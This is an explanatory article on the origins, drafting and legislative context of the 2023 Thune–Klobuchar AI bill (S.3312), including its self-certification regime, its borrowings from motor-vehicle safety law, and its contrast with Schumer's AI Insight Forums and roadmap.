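# The Origins of the Thune–Klobuchar AI Bill of 2023 (S.3312)

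## The six senators and how they came together

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023, or S.3312, was a United States Senate bill that would have made companies certify their own riskiest AI systems against federal standards. John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced it on 15 November 2023 with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and four other members of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024. The last recorded action in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* came on 18 December 2024, when the bill went onto the calendar of measures awaiting action by the full Senate. The Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

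### Congress and AI in 2023

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, Washington had so many competing AI proposals and hearings that it was difficult even to catalogue them, according to *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, an analysis of S.3312 from R Street, a free-market think tank. Axios (2023) counted four AI hearings in one week of September, the same week Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, opened his closed-door AI Insight Forums.

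A bill's sponsor is the senator who introduces it, and its cosponsors are colleagues who add their names, either that day or later. S.3312 formally had one sponsor. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* lists Thune as introducing it for himself and five others, with Klobuchar named first among the five. Reporters called her the "lead Democrat", an informal term for the member of the other party who works on the bill with the sponsor and helps bring in colleagues. Thune could hardly do without a Democratic partner. Democrats held the Senate majority in 2023 and chaired its committees, so they had most of the say over which bills came up, and most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster.

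A new bill normally goes first to the committee that covers its subject. The Commerce Committee's subjects include communications, consumer protection, the internet, interstate commerce, product safety and science policy, according to Wikipedia's *United States Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. All six sponsors of S.3312 sat on it, so the bill started with six supporters on a committee of 27.

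### Licensing or self-certification

Much of the debate in 2023 was about how the government should control the riskiest AI systems. Under licensing, a company needs government permission before building or releasing a product. Under self-certification, the company tests its own product against an official standard, declares to the government that the product meets it, and is held responsible if the declaration is false. Both could use the same technical standard, but they differ in who checks the product and when the government steps in, which is before release under licensing and often only after somebody has found a fault under self-certification.

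The most prominent licensing plan came from Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its ranking member (the senior member from the minority party). They announced a framework in early September 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body as the framework's leading item. Companies that developed sophisticated AI models, or models for high-risk situations, would have to register with that body, according to the law firm Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* adds that the body could audit companies that applied for licences, and that people could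 sue AI companies that harmed them. The framework was still a set of principles, and Blumenthal hoped to have detailed bill text by the end of the year. Because it had backers from both parties, the dispute over licensing did not run along party lines.

Licensing also had support outside Congress, including from some of the largest companies. The executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to check how AI was being used and license AI software.

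Thune's communications director, Ryan Wrasse, told Axios in July that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks with the federal government and enable more innovation. Presumably, his reasoning was that a licensing office can review only so many applications at a time, while a company that certifies itself does not have to wait. But a company that assesses its own products has a motive to be lenient, so self-certification depends on a regulator that can find and punish false or careless declarations. Thune's draft did let the Commerce Department take companies to court.

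R Street, which preferred Thune's approach, had the opposite worry. If the department kept adding requirements and threatening fines, it could become what the think tank called a "de facto licensing regulator". The two systems differ less in practice than on paper, since a company afraid to release a product until officials are satisfied is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

One common complaint about licensing also applied to Thune's draft. Axios reported scepticism about whether anyone could define which kinds of AI should face highly specific safety standards. Thune's draft had to sort AI systems by risk before it could say who must certify what, and R Street expected continuing controversy over which systems fell into which tier. Industry was also divided over licensing. R Street predicted that many developers would oppose the Blumenthal–Hawley plan, while Axios described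 licensing as an idea that big industry players championed, and reported that smaller firms and open-source developers feared the cost of certification. These accounts are compatible, since small companies often cannot afford the kind of department for dealing with regulators that a large company can.

### The sponsors and their posts

The committee's own list for the Congress of 2023–2024, Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Announces Subcommittee Memberships*, gives each senator's place on it.

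| Senator | Post on the Commerce Committee in 2023 | Other posts that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| John Thune (R, South Dakota) | Ranking member, Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband | Senate minority whip; chaired the full committee 2015–2019 |
| Amy Klobuchar (D, Minnesota) | Member of four subcommittees | Chair of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee |
| Roger Wicker (R, Mississippi) | Member of four subcommittees | Chaired the full committee 2019–2021 |
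| John Hickenlooper (D, Colorado) | Chair, Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security | |
| Shelley Moore Capito (R, West Virginia) | Member of three subcommittees | |
| Ben Ray Luján (D, New Mexico) | Chair, Subcommittee on Communications, Media, and Broadband | |

As Republican whip, Thune counted and rounded up votes for his party and was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. He and Wicker, two of the bill's three Republicans, had both chaired the committee that would decide whether it advanced. When Wicker took over the full committee in 2019, Thune took over the Communications Subcommittee, which Wicker had been running, according to NextTV's *Senate Communications Subcommittee Members Named*.

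On the Democratic side, Hickenlooper and Luján chaired the subcommittees whose subjects were closest to the bill's. Thune was Luján's Republican counterpart on the communications subcommittee, so the two had a working relationship before any AI bill. All six sponsors sat on that subcommittee, as did every other member of the Commerce Committee. Klobuchar held no chairmanship on Commerce, and her authority came from outside the committee. The law firm Akin identified her by her antitrust post in a note of 21 September 2023 on her work with Thune, and she was already the lead sponsor of a bill against deceptive AI-generated content in elections.

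Klobuchar and Thune had also led an earlier bill that became law, the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022. It dealt with the port congestion and high freight prices of that period, partly by barring ocean carriers from unreasonably refusing American exports. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *President Biden Signs Cantwell-Championed Ocean Shipping Reform Act*, the two senators introduced the bill in February 2022, the committee passed it on 22 March, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 31 March. President Biden signed it on 16 June. In its announcement, *Bill Signed S. 3580* (2022), the White House thanked four senators for their leadership: Klobuchar, Thune, Wicker and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the committee.

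That record shows that the pair could take a bill from introduction to signature in under five months, but it is weaker evidence that they could do the same with AI. The shipping bill had 29 cosponsors and more than 100 endorsing organisations, with farm and trade groups prominent among them, according to *Klobuchar, Thune Bipartisan Legislation to Help Fix Supply Chain*, from Sen. Amy Klobuchar's office. Klobuchar described the companies it constrained as "mostly foreign-owned", whereas many of the companies that an AI bill would constrain were American, and senators of both parties were anxious not to slow them down. Wicker and Hickenlooper were among the 29 cosponsors, though that means little with a list so long.

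One provision of the shipping act resembles, on a small scale, the self-certification in S.3312. Carriers had to certify that the late fees they charged complied with federal regulations, or face penalties. The likeness may be coincidence, since certification duties are common in federal law, but Klobuchar and Thune had sponsored a bill with such a duty a year before they proposed one for AI.

### From July to November

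The first public sign of the AI bill came on 18 July 2023, when Axios reported that Thune was "quietly shopping" a draft. Wrasse said that Thune's team was talking to members of both parties on the Commerce Committee and that he expected formal introduction after the August recess. No Democrat had yet publicly backed the draft, but IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, praised Thune's leadership in the same report. By 1 August Thune was asking companies and members of Congress for comments, as the law firm Akin noted in *Sen. John Thune (R-SD) Seeks Feedback on Draft Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023).

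Klobuchar's name appeared next, in FedScoop's *Top Republican working on ‘light touch’ AI bill*. A Senate source and an industry executive told the outlet that she was the lead Democrat. She declined to comment. The story's exact date is uncertain. It refers to the July report and describes a draft that had changed a good deal since, so it was published after 18 July. It was almost certainly published before 20 September, because Klobuchar discussed the bill openly that day.

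Another Senate source told FedScoop that Thune was "determined" to have a bipartisan product and wanted a substantive result, "not a messaging bill" (one meant to make a point, which its sponsor does not expect to pass). The source said there was no deadline. Burgan, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, published much the same remarks, along with the remark that Thune would introduce the bill "when it's ready".

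On Wednesday 20 September both senators confirmed the partnership in interviews for Politico's *Top GOP senator teams up with key Dem on ‘light-touch’ AI bill*. They expected to add a couple more cosponsors before introducing the bill that week or the next. Klobuchar said that Congress "just can't wait" to set standards for AI systems that affect people's lives, such as those behind credit ratings. Two days later a person involved with the measure still expected it to be introduced "as early as next week", according to Bloomberg Law's *Thune, Klobuchar Plan ‘Comprehensive’ AI Bill* (2023).

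Over eight weeks, the number of extra cosponsors grew from a couple to four, and when Thune introduced S.3312 on 15 November, the group had three Republicans and three Democrats. The announcement from Thune's office, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), named all six and noted that they belonged to the same committee.

It is not known why the bill missed its date by more than six weeks, or in what order the four newcomers joined. There are three plausible explanations for the delay, all of them guesses. The sponsors may still have been recruiting, since senators often add cosponsors in pairs, one from each party, and a sponsor who wants an even balance may have to wait for the second member of a pair. They may have been redrafting the text, which had already changed substantially between July and the FedScoop story. They may also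 have wanted to see President Biden's long executive order on AI, which he issued on 30 October, in the middle of the gap.

### Who did not sign

Neither Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's chair, nor Ted Cruz of Texas, its ranking member, was a cosponsor in November, although Cantwell had steered the shipping bill through the same committee the year before. Neither was listed as a sponsor on the version that the committee later sent to the full Senate, U.S. Senate's *S. 3312* (2023), though Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had joined by then.

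Neither Cantwell nor Cruz is known to have given a reason for their absence. In 2024 Cantwell led another AI bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, with Hickenlooper among its sponsors, and Cruz was one of a few Republicans who resisted attaching it to the annual defence bill, as recounted in Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Those events came later and concerned a different bill, so they do not show that rivalry explains Cantwell's absence or that hostility to regulation explains Cruz's. Cantwell did not stand in the way of S.3312, and formally reported it to the Senate in December 2024. By September 2026 Cruz was working with Klobuchar and Thune on a new AI safety bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety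 talks stall out in Senate*.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the senior Republican on Hickenlooper's consumer protection subcommittee, also did not sign on to the bill. Neither did Todd Young of Indiana, a Commerce Republican. Ambrose (2023) reported that Schumer had picked Young to help lead the Senate's development of AI legislation.

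## How the bill was written and which laws it follows

The text that Thune introduced on 15 November 2023 was at least the third version of his bill. Axios described one draft in July, and FedScoop later described another. Both outlets summarised the drafts in their own words, so small differences in wording may come from the reporters rather than the sponsors.

### From the July draft to the November text

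| | July draft | Autumn draft | Introduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Innovation and Accountability Act | AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act | As in the autumn draft |
| Duty for high-impact systems | Self-certification under a separate impact assessment | Not reported | Transparency reports |
| Tracing content and detecting AI-generated media | Not reported | Research and best practices | Research, best practices and a pilot programme |
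| Plan for certification | Five years | Not reported | Three years |
| Enforcement | Civil action | Fines and bans | Fines, and bans for intentional violations |

The largest change was to the lower tier. Under the July draft, companies that used AI for decisions on matters such as housing, jobs or credit would have had to certify those systems themselves. The November version only required them to describe the systems, and their plans for keeping them safe, in reports to the Commerce Department. It also dropped physical places of public accommodation, such as hotels and restaurants, from the list of high-impact uses.

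The upper tier seems to have shrunk as well. In July, according to Axios, the tier covered systems that affected biometric identification, critical infrastructure, criminal justice, or fundamental or constitutional rights. FedScoop also described a risk to constitutional rights as enough on its own to qualify a system. The introduced text requires a system to affect one of the other three areas and also pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. If both outlets read their drafts correctly, the sponsors removed every system outside those three areas from the tier.

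The bill offered small companies less relief than early reports suggested. Axios thought that exempting platforms with no more than 500 employees, or with personal data on no more than a million people a year, could ease small developers' fears about the cost of certification. The version in the Congressional Record exempts a commercial platform only if its owner is under both limits and averages less than $50 million in annual receipts. The exemption covers only the duty to tell users about generative AI, so a ten-person company that deployed a critical-impact system would still have had to certify it.

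Most of the new material in the autumn draft concerned research, and it became Title I of the introduced bill. NIST would study ways to record where content came from, such as watermarks and credentials attached to a file, and would develop best practices for detecting text, images, audio and video made by AI. The introduced text added a ten-year pilot programme in which at most two federal agencies would label their own digital content. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would study what kept the government from using AI. These provisions imposed no duties on companies, which probably made them easy to support.

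The certification plan shrank from five years to three, but the announcement from Sen. John Thune's office on the day of introduction still described a five-year plan. The office most likely wrote its summary from an older draft. The bill itself also appears to contain leftover wording, since Section 206 refers once to a "critical-impact foundation model", a term the bill never defines. The July draft defined generative AI by reference to foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses), but the introduced text dropped that definition.

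### Notices, reports and risk assessments

Section 202 makes it unlawful to run a large internet platform that uses generative AI unless the platform tells each user so, clearly and before the user interacts with AI-generated content. The platform may let users choose to see the notice only the first time. A platform that broke the rule would have 15 days to fix the violation after Commerce notified it, and the department could then use the penalties in section 208. But that section allows fines only against deployers of high-impact and critical-impact systems, so it is unclear whether Commerce could have fined a platform that deployed neither.

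Under the bill, the deployer of a high-impact system would have to report to Commerce before deploying it, every year afterwards, and whenever the system's purpose or the type of data it used materially changed. The report would cover the system's intended uses, the data it processes, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Deployers could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information. Commerce could demand a missing report and, after 15 days, penalise the deployer, but section 203 gave it no power to stop a system because of a report's contents.

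Other agencies would have had to write any stricter rules for this tier. Within a year, NIST would write recommendations for each sector, for example on how a housing regulator might oversee AI that screens tenants. The agencies could adopt them in full, adopt them in part or refuse, with reasons. The section's title refers to oversight by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies, but its text has NIST send the recommendations to "the Director" without specifying which director. DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023), a law firm's summary from the day after introduction, took this to mean the director of NIST, in which case NIST would be reporting to its own head.

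Deployers of critical-impact systems had to perform a full risk assessment. Thune's office described it as consistent with the structure of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide that NIST published in January 2023, and the text bears this out. The framework has four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. The bill's four subject areas follow them in order:

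- the company's policies on risk
- the context and capabilities of the system
- the methods for measuring its risks
- the resources and plans for dealing with them

The framework remained voluntary in general, but these companies would have had to explain how they handled each of its main subjects. Developers who supplied a system under contract would have had to give the deployer the information it needed for that explanation, including the sources of the training data and the system's known limitations.

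Both tiers depend on the phrase "significant risk", which the bill defines narrowly as a "combination" of dangers to individuals that are "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration". Because "and" joins the four adjectives, a risk seems to have to meet all four. A fault that could kill many people but would probably never occur is severe but not highly probable, and a wrongful arrest that ends within hours may not count as long-duration harm. Read literally, the definition excludes many systems that most people would call critical, though the Commerce Department or a court might have read "combination" more loosely and weighed the four together.

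### How the deadlines would have worked for a utility

Suppose an electric utility wants to run its grid with AI. The software would directly manage critical infrastructure, one of the three fields in the upper tier. It might still fail the test of significant risk, because large blackouts are rare and usually end within days, but this example assumes that it passes.

The bill sets the assessment deadline by the day the company makes the system "publicly available", a phrase that doesn't fit control-room software well. Suppose it means the day the software starts running the grid, say 1 June. The utility has to perform its assessment at least 30 days earlier, by 2 May. (DLA Piper's summary misreads the deadline as within 30 days of release.) The utility then has 90 days after completing the assessment to report to Commerce. If it finishes on 2 May, the report is due on 31 July, when the software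 has been running the grid for two months.

A utility that finished its assessment in February would have to report before June. A company that wants to delay scrutiny therefore has a reason to leave its assessment until the last permitted day.

Commerce could not have delayed the launch even if the utility had submitted its report early. The department could have asked the utility for more information, but section 206(a)(4) would have barred it from prohibiting a release based on the report or the answers. After the launch, the utility would have had to update the assessment at least every two years.

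### Standards, certificates and penalties

Certification would have started later, because the standards did not yet exist. Commerce would have had 180 days from enactment to appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 members. The bill provides for a balance of companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and includes consumer representatives, although Thune's office described the committee as "composed of industry stakeholders". Within a year of enactment, Commerce would also have had to produce the three-year plan, listing the TEVV standards it proposed and their order. The plan had to include a way of deciding whether a given standard was necessary or only duplicated an international one.

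Commerce could not issue a standard until it had submitted the plan to Congress and the committee. Each standard then had to go through committee review and public comment, and normally could not take effect for another 180 days. If the department had taken the full year to prepare its plan, no standard would have taken effect until about 18 months after enactment. It could have taken much longer, because the bill set no deadline for the first standard.

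Once a standard applied, the utility would certify to Commerce that its system complied. It could not do so if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false or misleading in some important respect. If it later found that the system did not comply, it would have to notify the department without undue delay, fix the problem and send a report within 10 days of that notice.

For each violation, Commerce could impose a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever was greater. It could ban a company from deploying a critical-impact system only if the violation was intentional. On a referral from Commerce, the Attorney General could also ask a court to halt a breach of the certification rules, whether or not the breach was intentional. All these penalties applied to deployers. A developer that withheld information from its customers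 would have broken the law, but section 208 set no fine for it.

### The motor vehicle safety statute

Many of these provisions come from the law on car safety. The shared wording shows this, but establishing why the sponsors used that law would take a statement from them or their staff. One plausible reason is convenience, since drafters like to reuse language that agencies and courts already know. Another is that cars are a familiar American example of self-certification.

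The rules for writing TEVV standards closely follow section 30111 of title 49, which goes back to a 1966 law. The United States Code's *Standards* (2018) and section 207 of S.3312 both require each standard to "be practicable" and "be stated in objective terms". A car safety standard must also "meet the need for motor vehicle safety", while an AI standard must "meet the need for safe, secure, and transparent operations" of the systems. Both texts require the department to consider whether a standard is "reasonable, practicable, and appropriate for the particular type" of product. Under both, a standard must take effect between 180 days and one year after it is issued, with an exception for good cause.

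The car statute also contains a five-year plan, which Congress added in 1991 and which may be the source of the five-year period in the July draft. That plan covers the government's own testing of products against standards already in force, while the plan in S.3312 was for deciding which standards to write. The AI bill has no equivalent programme of government testing. Commerce would act "upon learning" that a system did not comply, but the bill does not specify how Commerce would learn this if the company did not report it. This was a serious omission because the bill relied on companies to certify their own compliance.

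The certification rule in S.3312 is closer to the one for motor vehicles than to the one in the shipping act that Klobuchar and Thune had sponsored. Under the United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020), nobody may certify a vehicle if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that the certificate is "false or misleading in a material respect". S.3312 repeats both phrases. But a carmaker gives its certificate to the distributor or dealer, while an AI deployer would have given its certificate to the Commerce Department.

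The bill also borrowed the car law's temporary exemptions. The United States Code's *General exemptions* lets the Transportation Secretary exempt vehicles "on a temporary basis" and "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate", and S.3312 gives the Commerce Secretary the same power in the same words. The bill kept only one of the four main grounds for an exemption, that the exemption would help a company develop a new feature at least as safe as the standard requires. Under the car law, a carmaker that uses this ground can sell no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in a year, and the exemption lasts two years at most, but S.3312 sets no maximum number or period.

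### Thune's self-driving car bill

In September 2017, when Thune chaired the Commerce Committee, he introduced a bill to adapt car safety law to self-driving cars with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and two other senators. It reached the Senate calendar that November but went no further, according to LegiScan's *US SB1885*. Several of its provisions reappeared in S.3312 six years later.

The Senate's *AV START Act* (2017) required manufacturers to send the Transportation Department a safety evaluation report, but the department could not "condition" the sale of a vehicle on its review. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Section-by-Section Analysis* explained that the department could still use the information for enforcement. Section 206 of S.3312 has the same kind of limit under the same heading, "Limitation". Both bills also let a company say in its updates that nothing significant had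 changed, and called for "aggregate results" of any significant deviation from "expected performance".

The clearest sign of copying is in the sections on consumer education. Both bills set up a working group that ends two years after enactment and have it consider "emergency fallback scenarios", "operational boundary responsibilities" and "potential mechanisms that could change function behavior in service". These phrases suit a car that may have to hand control back to its driver, but are puzzling in a general AI bill, where the group might have to explain software that screens job applicants.

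S.3312 did not take everything over, and several of the changes made it weaker:

- **Timing.** Carmakers had to submit their report at least 90 days before selling a vehicle. In S.3312 the 90 days run from the completion of the assessment, which is why Commerce might first see the utility's report after the launch.
- **Publicity.** The Transportation Department had to publish the reports, apart from trade secrets and other confidential material. S.3312 contains no duty to publish the risk assessments.
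- **Responsibility.** A knowledgeable senior official had to certify that, as far as they knew, the report contained no untrue statement of a material fact. S.3312 has no such requirement for assessments.

Another change may have been an oversight. Both bills have a clause titled "Termination of obligation to disclose information", which ends the duty to report on a subject once a standard covers it. The duty ends when the standard takes effect in the car bill, but when the standard is issued in S.3312. A TEVV standard normally takes effect at least 180 days after it is issued, and during that time the utility would not have had to report to Commerce on that subject or meet the standard. A standard from another agency could also end the duty, as could one from a private standards body if Commerce judged that appropriate.

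The car bill would also have stopped states from setting their own rules for the design, construction and performance of self-driving vehicles. S.3312 had no preemption clause, so states could still have passed their own AI laws.

### Two borrowings from other fields

The bill's procedure for agencies' replies to NIST recommendations comes from transport safety law. *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, a section of the United States Code, gives the Secretary 90 days to reply in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The reply must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt "the complete recommendation", to adopt "a part" of it, or "to refuse". Section 205 of S.3312 gives agencies the same 90 days and the same choices. Like the Board, NIST would have had no power to compel adoption, but any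 refusal would have been public.

The bill took its fines from export control law, which the Commerce Department already enforced. The United States Code sets the maximum civil penalty under that law at $300,000 or "twice the value of the transaction", whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to *Penalties*, a page from the department's export-control bureau, BIS. The formula suits exports, which usually involve a sale with a price, but it is harder to apply to AI that a company runs for itself. If the utility had bought its grid software for $4 million, and Commerce treated that purchase as the transaction, the maximum fine for a violation would have been $8 million. If its own engineers had written the software, there might have been no transaction to value, and the maximum would have been $300,000.

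## How Thune set the bill against Schumer's process

While Thune was circulating drafts in the summer of 2023, Schumer was leading a separate effort that he hoped would produce a comprehensive AI law. Thune could not ignore it, because Schumer, as majority leader, largely decided which bills the full Senate debated.

### Schumer's framework and the group of four

Schumer led the work with three other senators. They first met on 17 May 2023, the day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress at a hearing to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* profiles the other members. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat and an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. Todd Young, the only one of the four on the Commerce Committee, had been Schumer's main Republican partner on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022,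 which subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing. Mike Rounds was the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. He and Thune, South Dakota's two senators, were working on AI separately.

A source in Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023) said the group was aiming for a comprehensive bill. Rounds described a more modest goal, telling Axios that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" but giving different efforts a way to come together.

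Schumer explained his plan on 21 June in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The prepared text, Schumer's *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, has one part on policy and one on procedure. The policy part named innovation as the "north star" and added four aims whose initials spell SAFE:

- security, which covered both foreign adversaries and workers' jobs
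- accountability, for harms such as biased hiring and the unpaid use of artists' work
- foundations, meaning democracy and especially elections
- explainability, meaning that users could find out why a system gave a particular answer

These were subjects for legislation, but Schumer proposed almost no rules for them. He came closest on explainability, where he wanted to require companies to build a way for users to understand, in simple terms, where an answer came from. He admitted that even experts could not always explain their systems' answers, and he asked experts and companies to propose a solution.

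In the procedural part, Schumer explained why he would not rely on ordinary hearings. At a hearing, senators make opening statements and then question witnesses for five minutes each, often on unrelated points. He argued that AI would have "evolved into something new" before Congress could act through hearings. He proposed to put executives, researchers, union leaders and critics in one room, where they could argue with each other and do "years of work in a matter of months".

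Schumer said the committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy. He listed Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee, among the chairs whose help he would need, and Thune among the senators he wanted to join the effort. Schumer had therefore publicly invited both of the bill's lead sponsors to take part three months before Thune criticised what he expected Schumer to propose.

### The nine forums

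After three summer briefings for senators, the four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine AI Insight Forums on six days. More than 150 experts took part, according to the roadmap the group published in May 2024. The roadmap's appendix lists them.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Some of the participants |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Inaugural forum | Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates; the president of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation |
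| 24 October | Innovation | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute |
| 1 November | Workforce; high-impact uses | Economist Daron Acemoglu; the heads of Clearview AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance |
| 8 November | Elections; privacy and liability | Michigan's secretary of state; the head of the Consumer Technology Association |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | The chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; a Spotify vice president |
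| 6 December | AI risks; national security | Computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; the head of Palantir |

About half of the 31 people listed for the first forum came from technology companies. Hawley refused to attend and called it a "giant cocktail party" for the industry (The Washington Times, 2024).

One of the forums held on 1 November addressed many of the same issues as S.3312. Participants discussed AI in housing, health care, finance and criminal justice, and some suggested testing high-impact systems before deployment. The sponsors introduced their bill two weeks later. It is unknown whether the discussion influenced the final text, but the main categories had already appeared in the July draft.

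### What Thune and Klobuchar told Politico

Thune spoke to Politico on 20 September, when only the first forum had taken place. He called his bill "a good marker" and contrasted it with "some of the more heavy-handed regulatory approaches" that he suspected would come from "Sen. Schumer and others who have designs on this issue". The next day, the law firm Akin repeated the remark as Thune's account of how his bill differed from Schumer's approach.

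In Congress, a marker is a bill that sets out a position for later negotiations. Thune may have expected to bargain over the text, or he may have wanted Republicans to have a bill to support if Schumer produced a stricter one. Either purpose is consistent with the Senate source's claim that this was not a messaging bill, since a senator can use a bill to set out a position and still hope it passes.

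Schumer's spokesperson, Allison Biasotti, replied that Schumer "does not view AI reforms as a partisan issue" and believed that only bipartisan action would work. But Thune had complained about heavy regulation, which a bipartisan plan such as Blumenthal and Hawley's can also impose.

Klobuchar objected to delay. Politico noted that some senators were growing impatient with the long listening process, then quoted her saying that Congress "just can't wait". In the remarks it quoted, she said it was important to have standards in place, but she did not name Schumer or predict that his rules would be too strict. Thune presented the bill as a way to limit regulation, while Klobuchar presented it as a way to get some sooner.

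Ryan Hagemann, who worked on AI policy at IBM, apparently saw no need to choose between the two efforts. He told Politico that Thune's bill struck "a very moderate balance" between leaving AI alone and licensing it. Earlier that month, he had praised Schumer's group to Bloomberg Government as practical and "compromise-oriented".

### How strict the rules should be

Schumer had proposed no detailed rules by 20 September, so Thune was comparing a draft bill with his own prediction of what Schumer would propose. He had some grounds for that prediction, because Schumer had warned in June of a "total free for all" without guardrails on how companies developed, audited and deployed AI. Schumer's idea on explainability was also more demanding than anything in S.3312, which would not have entitled anyone to an explanation of an AI system's answer.

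The idea of a new regulatory agency also came up often at the first forum, according to Axios' *Lawmakers plug away at AI legislative work* (2023). Schumer did not endorse it outright, but he told Axios that it had support among attendees.

There was also evidence against the prediction. In the June speech, Schumer had asked whether federal intervention to encourage innovation was necessary and had warned that forcing companies to reveal their intellectual property would stifle innovation. More importantly, he had chosen to work with two Republicans, Young and Rounds, who would have to agree to anything the group published jointly. That made a plan that most Republicans would call heavy-handed unlikely from the start.

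The prediction was still untested when Thune introduced the bill on 15 November. By then the group had held six of its nine forums. Thune's office told Axios that Schumer was aware of the bill. Axios added in *Thune unveils AI certification bill* (2023) that Schumer had not specifically endorsed any of the AI bills then before Congress, so the lack of an endorsement for S.3312 was not a sign that he was particularly hostile to it.

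The group's four senators released their 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. They recommended neither licensing nor a new AI regulator. Their most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. Schumer had called explainability perhaps the most important issue of all, but the senators now asked committees only to explore "if and when" a requirement might be necessary.

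S.3312 was stricter than the roadmap, since it contained duties and fines. Thune's remark was wrong as a forecast of what Schumer's process would produce. It is harder to judge whether he was right about what Schumer himself wanted, because the roadmap was a compromise among four people. Thune had also spoken of "others", and the Blumenthal–Hawley plan did fit his description.

The roadmap also left room for committees to write stricter rules than those in S.3312. The senators suggested banning the use of AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their general behaviour) and reviewing whether other uses should be "extremely limited or banned". They also wanted committees to work out when the government should require an evaluation of an AI model before deployment, whereas S.3312 left such assessments to the companies.

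### Sorting AI by use or by capability

The roadmap and the bill differed more clearly on how to decide which systems were risky. S.3312 sorted systems mainly by what companies used them for. The roadmap noted that forum participants had proposed several methods, including classification by use and thresholds based on computing power. It asked committees to consider a regime "that focuses on the capabilities of AI systems", with regular updates as those capabilities changed.

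Each approach misses products that the other covers. A simple program that helps a court decide on bail might be a critical-impact system under S.3312, though its capabilities would worry few people. A powerful chatbot that could help someone design a pathogen would fall outside that tier unless a company used it in one of the three listed fields.

The group supported some rules based on use. In the roadmap's section on high-impact uses, it supported "case-by-case requirements" on high-risk uses where necessary, including transparency and testing. It also supported standards for AI in critical infrastructure, one of the areas where S.3312 would have required certification. The roadmap never mentioned the Thune–Klobuchar bill, but a committee could have cited those passages in its favour.

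The omission is hard to interpret. The senators cited six other AI and technology bills by number, including the CREATE AI Act, a research bill that Heinrich, Young and Rounds had introduced with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Most of the six concerned research, funding or the collection of information. The group said its proposals were not "an exhaustive menu", and no explanation for leaving out S.3312 is known.

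### Whether to draft now or listen first

Klobuchar's complaint about speed holds up better than Thune's prediction. In June 2023, Schumer spoke of "months", not "years", but by January 2024 he was avoiding any timeline, according to The Hill. The roadmap appeared almost eleven months after his speech and six months after S.3312, and contained only recommendations. In September 2023, Bloomberg Law had seen the Thune–Klobuchar bill as a sign of interest in a shorter timeline than Schumer's.

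Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, went further in Communications Daily's *Senate Committees Take Lead After Schumer Wraps up AI Forums* (2024). He argued that Schumer set the agenda, so when Schumer said the Senate was not ready to move a bill, the result was a "whole year-plus where nothing really can happen".

That overstates what the forums prevented. Committees held AI hearings throughout the autumn, and Thune was free to introduce his bill before the forums ended. Schumer could withhold only time on the Senate floor, and S.3312 was not ready for the floor until its committee approved it in July 2024.

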